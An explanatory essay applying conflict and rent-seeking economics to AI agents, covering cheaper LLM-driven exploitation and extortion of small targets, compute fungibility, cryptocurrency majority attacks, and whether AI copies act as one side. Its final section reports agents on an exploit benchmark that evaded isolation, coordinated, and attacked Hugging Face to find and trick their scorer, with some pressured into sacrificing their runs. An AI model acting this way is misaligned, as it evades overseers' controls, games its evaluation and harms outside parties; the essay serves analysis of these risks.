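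If side 1 has a larger advantage, with fighters 16 times as effective, its effort is 100 and side 2's is 400. Side 1 then wins 80% of the time, but total fighting is still 500. Evidence that an AI system attacks far better than its rivals therefore helps predict who will win, but it is not enough on its own to predict that society will spend more on conflict. The model leaves out damage. More effective fighters might destroy more of what they fight over, even if they use no more compute.

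### A prize of fixed value

The rent-seeking contest, a model that goes back to Gordon Tullock's work in 1980, covers fights over a fixed prize such as a government contract or a bank's deposits. Suppose that n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V and that each attack costs c. A rival that makes x attacks wins with probability 1/n if the others make the same number. One more attack raises its chance by m(1/n)(1 − 1/n)/x, and it keeps adding attacks until the expected gain equals the cost:

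m(n − 1)V / (n²x) = c

Each rival therefore spends cx = mV(n − 1)/n², and together they spend

total spending = mV(n − 1)/n

Total spending does not depend on the cost of an attack. With V = 1,000 and m = 1, total spending is 500 for two rivals and 900 for ten. Two rivals spending 500 in total can make 50 attacks between them if each attack costs 10, or 500 if each costs 1.

The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of how much a society fights. A company that sees ten times as many intrusion attempts as last year may be facing attackers who spend the same amount as before. The cost of the attempts matters, as does the value of what the attackers want. If that value stays the same while the rest of the economy grows, the share of resources spent on fighting falls.

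Dube and Vargas, in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, found both effects in Colombia's civil war. When coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, violence rose most in the municipalities that grew the most coffee, because lower wages made it cheaper for armed groups to recruit. A rise in oil prices increased conflict in the oil region, where local governments had more revenue to steal. The coffee result fits a contest in which fighters' wages fell but the prize did not shrink with them, and the oil result fits a rise in V.

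One-sided advantages work differently here than in the production model. If one of two rivals has attacks four times as effective, each spends 160 instead of 250, so the total drops from 500 to 320 (derived here). The weaker rival can expect to win less, and the stronger one needs less effort to stay ahead. In the production model, the stronger side puts what it saves on fighting into output, which gives the weaker side more to fight for.

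### Attacks with a fixed cost

Both neutrality results assume that a side can scale its effort down smoothly and still have some chance of winning. Many attacks, however, yield nothing until the attacker has done a minimum amount of work. The attacker has to find a weakness and learn to exploit it, so a target worth less than that work is safe. A fall in the cost of attack can therefore expose targets that were previously not worth attacking.

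Suppose that an attack takes 10 units of compute to prepare and always succeeds. Five targets hold goods worth 20 units each, and 200 hold goods worth 2 each. Only the five large targets are worth attacking, so attackers use 50 units, or 5% of the 1,000 in the economy. If preparation takes 1 unit instead, all 205 targets are worth attacking. Attackers then use 205 units, more than 20% of the total, and the value of the goods they take rises from 100 units to 500. Without the small targets, the same reduction in preparation would have cut the compute used on attacks from 50 units to 5 (derived here).

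The effect of cheaper attacks on total attack spending depends on how quickly targets become more numerous as their value falls. If the number of targets worth more than x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack multiplies the number of attacks by 10ᵃ and the spending on them by 10ᵃ⁻¹ (derived here). Spending stays the same if a = 1, roughly triples if a = 1.5, and falls by about two thirds if a = 0.5. Showing that cheap AI attackers will raise the fighting share therefore requires evidence about the targets as well as the attackers.

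Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, predict that large language models will make small targets profitable for criminals. They estimate what an attack is worth as

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw. It costs less to develop one for a program with 10,000 users than for one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. By one estimate, an attacker who spends even $1,000 on development must be able to reach several thousand users to expect any profit. Criminals therefore concentrate on popular software, although less popular programs are usually easier to break into. Honest security researchers also neglect the less popular programs, since finding flaws in them brings little money or recognition.

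Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could search such programs cheaply. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the source code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, and asked it to report flaws. The model reported 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them severe. The search cost $270, or $90 for each severe flaw. They judged that such attacks would probably not be profitable yet, because even companies with millions of users pay only $501 on average for a report of a similar flaw, and an extension with a few hundred users offers an attacker much less.

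Human labour may have been a bigger obstacle than the price of the model. The search cost $90 per severe flaw, or 9 cents per user for a target with 1,000 users. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not build and test the exploits, so people had to check all 54 reports. If each check took an hour at $50, the checking would cost $2,700, ten times as much as the search, and would raise the cost of each severe flaw to $990 (derived here). More recent models can do much of that work, so the 2025 conclusion about profitability may no longer hold. Small targets can also be slow to repair. Only one of the developers the researchers contacted replied and fixed the flaw.

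Models can also make small targets more attractive by raising the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware locks every victim's files and makes the same demand, because studying each victim would take too much human work. A model can read a victim's messages and look for whatever that person would pay most to protect. The researchers tried this on half a million emails from the energy company Enron. A language model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a standard tool, and made fewer mistakes. It cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool, so the extra expense pays off if a password is worth more than about 40 cents. A more expensive model worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use against him.

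Some of these costs recur with every victim, which limits how small a worthwhile target can be. In another test, a model working through a bank's website transferred $500 at a cost of about $3. At that price, stealing $2 would lose money even if finding the flaw had cost nothing. But the limit falls as models get cheaper. GPT-4o mini found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price.

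Attackers can also tolerate unreliable agents. If one attempted exploit in ten fails because the agent reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the expected value, but the same error rate could make the agent useless for safety-critical work. An unreliable agent may therefore earn little in lawful work and still be a useful attacker, the combination that makes a low-earning side dangerous in the standard model.

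The experiments measure the cost of attacking small targets, not how often criminals attack them. If the prediction is right, incident records should show attacks on little-used software and on victims with little to steal growing faster than attacks overall. A rise in total attacks would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because rivals for a fixed prize also attack more often when attacks get cheaper.

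## Testing how freely compute moves into attack

The price of compute measures what a fighter costs only if the same compute can be used to produce or attack. The model has so far assumed full fungibility, meaning that a side can switch a unit of compute from production to attack without delay or loss of effectiveness, no equipment suits only one use, and no owner or provider can refuse the switch. Each of these assumptions can fail for AI agents, and some failures change the fighting share far more than others.

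### What gets in the way

A loss of effectiveness when compute moves into attack matters least. Compute may be only 60% as effective in attack as in production, perhaps because developers trained the agent for office tasks. If both sides have the same loss, it cancels out under the ratio form, as equal gains do, and each side still puts 250 units into fighting.

A provider's ability to refuse service matters more. Someone who uses a model through a provider's service has neither the model's files nor the hardware, so the provider can reject requests or close the account. Someone who has the files can run the model on any suitable machine, although a cloud company that rents out the machine can still switch it off. If only a fraction f of each side's compute can move into attack, the fighting share is f or m/(m + 1), whichever is smaller. With f = 0.1, each side fights with 50 units and expects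 an income of 450, compared with 250 without the limit (derived here). Provider rules would then limit fighting as a disarmament treaty would, even though neither side could enforce such a treaty.

If a rule limits only side 1, to at most 50 units for fighting, side 2 does best by using 174. The fighting share drops from 50% to 22%, but side 2 expects an income of 603 and side 1 only 174 (derived here). Restrictions that only law-abiding developers follow can therefore reduce fighting but leave those developers much worse off.

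The effect of delay depends on which side has to wait. In the basic model, one unit of attack against an unarmed side wins everything, which assumes the victim cannot switch compute to defence before the attack succeeds. If switching to attack takes a week and the rival can see it happening, surprise is impossible. If an attack takes minutes and defenders need a week to repair their systems, both sides have to arm in advance.

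Specialised AI chips are a weaker obstacle to moving compute from production into attack than one might expect. A chip designed to run language models is poor at many other calculations, but it runs an agent that writes exploits just as well as one that writes invoices, because running either one uses the kind of arithmetic the chip is specialised for.

Inputs other than compute may be the largest obstacle. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check agents' work will be the limit on growth. They point out that the first widely adopted AI products produced output a person can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. They offer a theory and do not measure how tight the limit is. But if they are right, a side could own a great deal of compute that adds little to its output.

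### When extra compute has little left to produce

Suppose a side that uses R − G units of compute for production has an output of (R − G)ᵃ, where a is at most 1. With a = 0.25, doubling the compute used for production raises output by only 19%.

The gain from moving a unit into fighting is the same as before, (m p₁ p₂ / G₁) × Y. The loss is now a(R − G₁)ᵃ⁻¹, the output of the last unit at work, and side 1 would have expected the fraction p₁ of it. Setting the two equal and cancelling p₁ gives

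m p₂ Y / G₁ = a(R − G₁)ᵃ⁻¹

If the sides are equal, p₂ is one half and Y is 2(R − G)ᵃ. Substituting these and dividing both sides by (R − G)ᵃ⁻¹ leaves m(R − G)/G = a, so

G = mR / (m + a)

and the fighting share is m/(m + a) (derived here). The table applies this to the running case, with m = 1 and 500 units per side.

| a | Compute fighting, per side | Fighting share | Output lost to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
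| 1 | 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 286 | 57% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 333 | 67% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 400 | 80% | 33% |

When a is 0.25, the last unit of compute used for production adds only a quarter of what the average unit does, so a side gives up little output by moving it to fighting, while the prize is the whole pool. The last column moves the other way because output falls little when the compute removed was adding little. A high share of compute used for fighting can therefore overstate the loss of goods from a conflict.

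The formula assumes that attack does not face the same bottleneck. If G units of compute yield only Gᵇ units of fighting effort, m becomes mb and the fighting share is mb/(mb + a). With m = 1 and both a and b at 0.25, the share is back at 50%. It reaches 80% only if attack needs nothing but compute while work also needs something else (derived here).

The need to check results may well limit attack less than it limits production. An intruder can test a stolen password by trying it, whereas a client may need an expert to judge a legal brief. However, Carlini and colleagues needed to check results by hand, which suggests that checking was also a problem for attackers in 2025.

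### Whether taking or making uses more compute

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2011), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, studied a similar choice for workers who can leave their jobs to steal. Their economy has two industries, one of which uses much more capital per worker than the other, and world markets set the price of both products. Stealing uses only labour. If x of the L workers steal, they take a fraction T(x) of all output, and each additional thief adds less to the total. Workers switch until thieves and honest workers earn the same:

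(T(x) / x) × total output = (1 − T(x)) × wage

Let K be the amount of capital and ρ the return on a unit of capital divided by the wage. Total output is then the wage times (ρK + L − x), and the condition simplifies to

T(x) / x = 1 / (ρK + L)

A higher ρ means that there is more to steal relative to the wage a thief gives up, so more people steal.

One of their numerical examples has 100 units each of capital and labour and T(x) = x/(150 + x), so the number of thieves is 100ρ − 50. If the price of the capital-intensive product rises from 0.90 to 0.95 of the other product's price, ρ rises from 0.73 to 0.86 and the number of thieves from 23 to 36 (derived here). The higher price makes the capital-intensive industry grow and the other shrink. The shrinking industry releases more workers per unit of capital than the growing one would hire at the old wage, so the wage falls.

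Better technology in the capital-intensive industry has the same effect. In another of Dal Bó and Dal Bó's examples, a 5% improvement increases total production, but larger improvements reduce it because so many workers turn to stealing. A shock that raises wages can still increase conflict if it raises the value of what thieves can take by more. These results hold only if stealing uses more labour per unit of capital than the economy as a whole. Dube and Vargas tested a version of this model in Colombia, with coffee as the labour-intensive product and oil as the capital-intensive one.

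Compute can replace labour in this argument if attack uses compute more intensively than production does. A boom in products that need little compute, such as land or minerals, would then draw compute into attack, while a boom in services that agents provide would draw it back into production.

Cheaper compute has a less direct effect because it changes the supply of an input. In the thieves example, if ten more workers arrive while world prices stay the same, all ten become thieves (derived here). Each new worker who took a job would add to what thieves can steal without lowering the fraction they take, which depends only on the number of thieves. In the two-sided model, by contrast, a side's rival also adds fighters, and the fighting share stays at m/(m + a) however much compute there is.

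That neutrality ends if extra compute tightens a bottleneck in production. Suppose each unit of compute makes one unit of goods, but each side has only enough people to check 300 units of goods. A side with 500 units of compute still puts 250 into production and 250 into fighting, so the limit makes no difference. If cheaper compute raises each side's endowment to 1,000, each side can use only 300 units for production and puts the other 700 into fighting, so the fighting share rises from 50% to 70% (derived here). This assumes that nobody outside the conflict will rent the spare compute and that attacks don't need to be checked by the same people.

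### Mining as a test case

In cryptocurrency mining, the same machines can earn an honest income or attack. Bitcoin's blockchain is a public record of payments with no central bookkeeper. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of payments by guessing numbers until one fits, and the winner collects a reward. If two versions of the record conflict, miners accept the one that took more computing work to produce. Anyone with more computing power than all the other miners combined can therefore rewrite recent payments. In the usual fraud, called a double spend, the attacker sends coins to an exchange, sells them, withdraws the proceeds and then publishes a version of the record in which the coins were never sent.

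Budish (2025), in *Trust at Scale*, reduces the economics of such attacks to three conditions. Let N be the units of computing power at work, c the cost of running one unit for the time it takes to add a block, and P the reward per block. Miners join until the reward just covers their costs:

Nc = P

An attacker who brings q times the honest miners' power for as long as it takes to add t blocks pays qtNc. If a successful attack is worth V, deterring it requires

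qtNc > V

Replacing Nc with P gives the third condition:

P > V / (qt)

In the 2024 draft of the paper, Budish calculates that the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times the honest miners' power for about 14 blocks. Multiplying these gives qt ≈ 20, so the reward for each block has to exceed 5% of what an attacker could gain. Protecting Bitcoin against an attack that would gain $1 billion would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and this cost rises in proportion to the attacker's potential gain.

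The attacker also collects the rewards for blocks in the new version, which may offset some of the rent. These rewards cover all of it if the attacker is as efficient as honest miners and the coin keeps its price.

An attack on Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency, came close to this pattern. On 31 July 2020 someone rented mining power through NiceHash, which Forkast describes as an online platform connecting sellers of computing power with customers who want to mine. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reports that the attacker paid about $192,000 for the power, double the usual price. The attacker mined in secret for 12 hours, then replaced more than 3,500 blocks and double-spent 807,260 coins worth $5.6 million, about 29 times the rent. The attacker also earned 13,000 coins in block rewards, worth about $91,000 at the same exchange rate, which is close to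 the $96,000 the power would usually have cost (derived here).

Even in this case, besides compute, the attacker needed to hold $5.6 million worth of coins before the attack began. The fraud also depended on an exchange that would credit the deposits and let the attacker withdraw the proceeds within hours.

### Renting power and owning machines

The attacker of Ethereum Classic had no machines to lose, unlike most Bitcoin miners, who since 2013 have used specialised chips that can only do Bitcoin's calculation and closely related ones. These chips can switch instantly from honest mining to attack, so they are fully fungible between the two uses that matter in a conflict model. But if the attack ruins the currency, their owner cannot sell them to anyone else.

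If each unit of power needs a machine worth M, and an attack wipes out that value, the attacker loses NM as well as the running costs. Leaving those costs aside, deterrence requires NM > V. Let r be the interest and depreciation on a machine over the time it takes to add a block, and μ the share of mining costs that goes on machines. Then NM = μP/r, and the condition becomes

P > (r / μ) × V

With Budish's figures for Bitcoin, r/μ is 0.002% when the attacker's machines are at risk, compared with 5% when the attacker pays only running costs, so the same protection costs about 2,500 times less. At a reward of $250,000 per block, an attack costs about $5 million to run, while the machines at risk are worth $12.5 billion.

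*Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work Based Cryptocurrencies* (Garratt and van Oordt, 2020) treats fungibility as a matter of degree, measured by how much of a machine's purchase price its owner could recover in another use. The owner could recover none of the price for chips that can only mine, part of it for graphics processors, and all of it for general-purpose hardware. In the paper's calibration, the loss of future mining income can raise the cost of an attack a thousandfold. Bitcoin Gold's designers gave up this protection when they excluded specialised equipment so that anyone with an ordinary computer could take part. In May 2018, an attacker double-spent about $18 million on the network.

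Specialised chips may not protect a currency if they can also mine a larger one, because an attacker who ruins the smaller currency can move the chips to the larger one. A fall in the currency's price also weakens the protection. Miners who have already paid for their machines keep running them, so total mining power stays high, but each machine has less future income to lose. Garratt and van Oordt conclude that more mining power does not automatically make an attack less likely.

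AI chips resemble the mining machines that can switch to a larger currency. They can serve any customer, so attacking one victim would hardly affect the chips' resale value. An owner who attacks has much to lose only if somebody can seize the chips or bar the owner from the market.

This risk can enter the two-sided model as λ, the expected loss on each unit of compute that a side uses to fight, measured in goods and on top of the output given up. With equal sides and constant returns in production, the best effort becomes

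G = mR / (m + 1 + 2λ)

Suppose a machine is worth 20 periods of output and m = 1. Sides that rent their compute have λ = 0 and use half of it for fighting. Owners who face a 5% chance of seizure have λ = 1 and use a quarter. If seizure is certain, λ is 20 and the fighting share is 2.4%. The sides gain nothing from the threat of seizure, because they lose exactly as much to expected seizures as they save by fighting less (derived here). Society gains if the seized machines keep working for someone else.

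### Replies to Budish

Replying to the first draft of Budish's argument, Joshua Gans noted in *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* (Digitopoly, 2018) that the result depends on computing power being fungible, and that chips with no other use make Bitcoin more robust. Budish accepts the point but objects that this protection works only if an attack makes the currency collapse. A collapse would also hurt honest owners, and it could be the attack's purpose, since anyone who had bet on a lower price would profit. In April 2024, open contracts on Bitcoin's future price were worth about $24 billion on the major cryptocurrency exchanges.

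Other critics expect the people who run Bitcoin to respond. They could restore the old record and change the mining calculation, but the change would make honest miners' chips worthless along with the attacker's, and the next attacker would again risk only rent. Moroz and colleagues suggest that a victim could assemble its own majority of mining power and restore the original record. Budish accepts the reasoning, but it requires every large participant to be ready to counter-attack at any moment, which in the conflict model means staying armed.

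The cryptocurrency Ethereum tries to put an attacker's wealth at risk even if the currency doesn't collapse. Participants lock up coins as a stake, and the software can confiscate the stake of anyone who signs two conflicting records. This can work against smaller attackers if the network is reliable, but an attacker who holds two thirds of the stake can withdraw it before the penalty takes effect.

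Courts could also punish an attacker, whatever hardware the attacker used. Budish agrees that this would work and objects only that Bitcoin was supposed to do without governments. That objection doesn't apply to AI agents in general, because a society that uses them can still have courts.

Huberman, Leshno and Moallemi argue that conventional finance is expensive too, because its firms have market power. Budish replies that the security costs of conventional finance do not have to grow in proportion to the sums at stake, since the same police and courts protect many transactions.

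### Signs of too much fungibility

A model probably lets compute move too freely into attack if it has any of these features:

- It counts all the compute a side uses as potential fighting effort, including machines and models that other people control. If the conclusion changes when only a tenth of that compute can move, it depends on who can refuse.
- Work needs people, money or legal standing in the model, but attack needs only compute. The Ethereum Classic attacker needed $5.6 million in coins and a cooperative exchange.
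- Renters and owners face the same cost of attacking, although an owner may lose the machines.
- Attackers switch at once, while defenders cannot respond until the attack is over.
- It predicts an attack wherever the takings exceed the rent, and the record shows few. Budish lists eight majority attacks on offshoots of Bitcoin and Ethereum between 2018 and 2021. If many more would have paid at the going rent, something other than the price of compute was holding attackers back.

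## Deciding whether copies form one side or many

The models so far treat each contender as a single unit. Skaperdas states this assumption explicitly for countries, leaving out disputes between domestic groups and the temptation to let others do the fighting. When the contenders are copies of an AI agent, this assumption matters more than any other. A hundred copies might be one side with a hundred workers, a hundred rivals, or a side that unites against outsiders while its members compete over the gains.

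### How fighting grows with the number of sides

Suppose that n sides each hold R units of compute. Each side's best effort follows from the same first-order condition as before, except that its rivals now win with a combined chance of 1 − p:

G = m(1 − p)Y

If the sides are equal, p is 1/n and the pool Y is n(R − G). Substituting these gives G = m(n − 1)(R − G), so the fighting share is

m(n − 1) / (1 + m(n − 1))

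With two sides, this formula becomes the familiar m/(m + 1). Hausken derives the same formula for a single group of n agents, where each agent can expect an income of R/(1 + (n − 1)m).

The share rises because each side bears less of the damage it does. Each bears half of the lost output when there are two sides, but only 1% when there are a hundred.

The table shows the results for m = 1. In the middle columns, the sides share a fixed 1,000 units of compute, and in the last two, each side brings 500 units of its own.

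| Sides | Fighting share | Output, 1,000 units in all | Income per side | Output, 500 units per side | Income per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 500 | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| 10 | 90% | 100 | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| 100 | 99% | 10 | 0.1 | 500 | 5 |

Total output stays at 500 however many newcomers join with their own compute, because the extra fighting uses up exactly what they add. If newcomers run on compute that somebody already holds, output falls in proportion to the number of sides. The middle columns apply to a family of copies that breaks up, and the last two to a new developer that arrives with its own data centre.

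A low m does little to limit fighting once there are many sides. If m is 0.1, two sides devote 9% of their resources to fighting, ten devote 47%, and a hundred devote 91%.

The number of copies does not by itself change the share of compute used for fighting. Suppose each copy needed so little compute that the 1,000 units could support a million copies. If half a million served each of two sides, the fighting share would still be one half and output would still be 500. If every copy pursued its own ends, the formula would give an output of 0.001 (derived here), which could not last because the copies would earn too little to keep running. A prediction of ruinous conflict based on the number of copies therefore needs to explain why the copies would be rivals.

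A family of copies may also break up while its opponent stays whole. Suppose side 2 keeps its 500 units while side 1 splits into 50 copies with 10 units each, and each copy seeks only its own gain. Each copy would like to fight with more than it has, so it puts in all 10 units and produces nothing. Side 2's best reply is to fight with 207 units. The share of all units used for fighting rises from 50% to 71%, and output falls to 293. The copies together expect 207 of that output and side 2 expects 86, whereas each side expected 250 when side 1 held together (derived here). The break-up hurts the opponent much more than the family because the separate copies stop caring how much their fighting reduces output. An opponent that hopes to gain by dividing its rival should first check whether it would lose in this way.

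### One side posing as many

Sometimes a contest treats one side as many because nobody can tell who stands behind each entrant. If a side divides its effort G equally among k entrants, their combined weight in the ratio form is

k × (G/k)ᵐ = k^(1−m) × Gᵐ

Splitting a side's spending equally among k entrants therefore multiplies its weight by k^(1−m), which is a gain only if m is below 1. Suppose two sides each spend 100 units and m is 0.5. A single entrant has a weight of 10, the square root of 100. Four entrants with 25 units each have a weight of 5 apiece and 20 together, which raises their side's chance of winning against a single entrant from 50% to 67%. A hundred entrants with one unit each would raise it to 91%. With m = 1 splitting changes nothing, and with m = 2 splitting into four would cut the side's chance to 20%.

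Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, studied the same problem in cryptocurrency mining, where anyone can open any number of accounts. They asked how to divide a blockchain's reward among miners so that nobody gains by splitting into several accounts or merging with others. If miners care only about average income, the whole reward is always paid out, and shares don't depend on names, the only rule that works is to divide the reward in proportion to computing power, which corresponds to m = 1. Shares based on the square root of computing power reward splitting, and shares based on its square reward merging. If miners dislike risk, no rule that pays anything can prevent both splitting and merging, so cautious contenders have a reason to combine even at m = 1.

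Free splitting can also raise the fighting share. Suppose that m is 0.5 but a side can enter as many copies as it likes, provided that each has at least 5 units. It does best to enter G/5 copies, which makes their total weight proportional to G. The contest then works as if m were 1, so the fighting share rises from a third to a half and output drops from 667 to 500 (derived here). There are still only two sides, and neither gains an advantage.

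These effects arise only in contests that judge each entrant separately, such as some votes, queues and prize competitions. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) shows that prize rules can reward an operator for posing as several contestants even without the ratio form. Suppose that everyone who passes a threshold shares a prize of 1,000 equally, and one other contestant qualifies. An operator who has done enough work to pass the threshold four times gets 500 under one name but 800 under four. If there are first and second prizes, an operator with two strong identities may collect both. By contrast, *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) describes a purchasing contest based on the ratio form with m = 1, in which an operator earns no more from several bids than from one.

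### Shulman's case for a single body

Writers on brain emulation disagreed about whether copies would share a goal. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

People are much more productive at some moments than at others, so the owner of an emulation could save it when it is most productive, start a copy from that state for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A group could also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment, but members of a superorganism would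 accept it.

The same methods would produce copies with reliable motives. Developers could put copies of a saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect its software directly. Every copy made from that saved state would start with the same loyalties. Experience might change those loyalties later, but a copy could agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh one.

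Shulman did not think this required strange minds. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might regard deletion as no worse than losing the memory of an evening. Others might die for a cause, as soldiers do. Even an emulation that cares only about its own future has a reason to create loyal copies. If it is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, it will want them to care about each other.

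Competition would then help loyal groups of copies spread. If wages are close to the cost of running a copy, a group that is modestly more productive can outbid everyone else for hardware. A loyal group can also limit its numbers to keep its earnings up, without courts to punish members who make extra copies. A country that banned such groups would risk falling behind one that allowed them.

Shulman gives a military example in which two powers have weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other completely but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who care about their own survival would face a 90% chance of death. Once it had built new hardware with the spoils, a superorganism would only have to replace its lost members, as it does every day.

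This example counts lives, but in a conflict model the scarce resource is compute. If retaliation destroyed the hardware as well, an aggressor with 500 units would have 50 left. It would have to double its hardware 4.3 times to reach the 1,000 units the two powers once held together. That would take a few months if the economy doubled every few weeks, which Shulman considered possible, but about three years if compute grew 2.6-fold a year, Li's estimate of the recent rate (derived here). The attack is therefore worthwhile only if the aggressor can rebuild quickly or if victory is worth a long wait.

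Loyalty among copies makes a side stronger in war, but it might also make peace easier, because loyal copies could police the disarmament treaty that the standard model has no way to enforce. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams with copies from each side. Every inspector could raise the alarm independently, but could send only short, public messages. The teams would regularly return to saved states, so they could not bring home secrets that would help in an attack. If such inspections worked, each side could credibly promise not to fight.

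### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to achieve and that other means can accomplish much of what they do. He observed that in nature and in human organisations, the parts of a successful system often share values closely on a small scale, as in one brain or one team, but much less across a species or a nation. Shared values also do not guarantee coordination, since agents that want the same thing can still get in one another's way.

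Hanson doubted that values can be stored in a small file, separate from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and correcting every divergence could take a great deal of work. Resetting copies to a single saved state avoids the divergence but erases what they have learned. There may be no easy way to merge the knowledge of a thousand specialised copies into one mind. Without one, a group that keeps only one version would have a copy that is good on average but worse at each job than a specialist.

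Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains Shulman described. Before its creation, an emulation could agree to start with certain resources and to stop running when it could no longer pay its running costs. Emulations would need property rights in any case, to protect them from other families of copies. Applying the same rules within a family would add little to the cost, and Hanson saw no free gain from coordinating through shared values instead.

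The two disagree less about copies of the same agent than their exchange suggests. In a note added to the post, Hanson accepted that all the workers in some line of work might be copies of one highly trained emulation, and that such copies would find it easier to share values and coordinate. He objected to extending this to groups that span a nation or the world, but a model of two sides with a hundred copies each doesn't require that extension.

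Contracts, unlike shared values, need someone to enforce them. A developer can enforce rules among copies on its own hardware, but not among copies that have escaped its control. Once copies have escaped, those held together by contract might split into rivals, while those that share a goal might not. Shulman's resetting looks more practical for AI agents than it did for emulations, because agents that run on one language model start from the same files, and many stop when their task is done.

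### What imperfect loyalty costs

Loyalty can also be partial. Garfinkel (2003), in *On The Stability Of Group Formation*, models people who join forces to win a resource and then use it together. Forming groups makes the conflict over the resource less severe, but the winners then have a conflict over how to divide what they produce.

Hausken's model measures both conflicts. Suppose that there are K sides with n members each, and let m₁ be the decisiveness of fighting within a side, meaning how strongly a member's effort against its fellows raises its share of the side's takings. His formula for the cost of fighting in a firm with several divisions implies a fighting share of

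1 − 1 / ([1 + (K − 1)m] × [1 + K(n − 1)m₁])

The table shows the results for the running case, with 100 copies on each of two sides and m = 1 (derived here).

| Decisiveness within a side (m₁) | Fighting share | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.001 | 58% | 417 |
| 0.01 | 83% | 168 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 24 |

When m₁ is 0.01, a copy that doubles its effort against its fellows raises its share of the takings by only 0.7%. Output still falls by two thirds, because all 200 copies try to raise their share and each bears just 1/200 of the loss it causes. The formula applies to copies that first decide how hard to fight the other side and then fight one another. If they chose both efforts at once, output would be 251 instead of 168 (derived here), which is still half of what loyal copies would produce.

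These figures help weigh Hanson's objection. If resetting keeps m₁ at zero where it would otherwise be 0.001, both sides gain from it as long as the lost skills reduce their output by less than about 17%. Another way to keep m₁ at zero is to give copies nothing of their own to fight over. A copy that has no account and cannot keep any of the takings gains nothing by beating other copies, whatever its values.

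Disloyalty can also reduce fighting, because members may shirk instead of grabbing. Suppose that two sides compete for a prize of 1,000, and each member pays for its own effort but shares any winnings equally with 99 others. Each side would spend 250 if it acted as a unit. But a selfish member receives a hundredth of what its effort wins for the side, so each side spends 2.5 in all, and total spending falls from 500 to 5 (derived here). Loyal copies would not shirk, so over a fixed prize they would spend a hundred times as much as selfish ones.

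Shirking has little effect when all output goes into a common pool, since a member that works instead of fighting has to share what it makes anyway. Hausken finds a similar contrast between fixed-prize and production models. With two groups of ten and every decisiveness parameter set to 1, agents in the fixed-prize model put 180 times as much effort into fighting one another as into fighting the other group, while in the production model the two efforts are almost equal.

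Free-riding can even change whether a society holds together. Hirshleifer found that high decisiveness or low incomes end the balance between production and fighting, but he assumed that each contender acts as a unit. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) drops that assumption and lets group members be tempted to leave the fighting to fellow members. The balance then survives high decisiveness and strict income requirements, although it becomes gradually easier to upset as decisiveness and the cost of fighting rise. Hirshleifer's warning about decisive technology therefore applies most directly to sides whose members have no conflicts of interest with each other, as Shulman expected of copies.

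### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large number of AI agents began working together, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of skill at finding and using software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

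About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, and sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them anyway.

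The agents soon divided up the work, though nobody had put them in teams. One coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. More than 90% of the agents on the board took part in the attack. The investigators saw little sign of free-riding. Agents shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and some passed on their notes as their runs ended.

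Some agents also gave up their own runs to do experiments that would help the others but would probably make the agent doing them fail its task. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. Many volunteers believed they had already lost. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another tried to delay its experiment by two hours before giving in. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting it, because it judged the danger to its score too great.

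Cooperation sometimes broke down. The agents developed rules for placing a hold on shared work or vetoing a plan, but not all of them followed the rules, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Others complained that someone had changed work they had asked the group to leave alone. After an accidental impersonation, some agents began to sign their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

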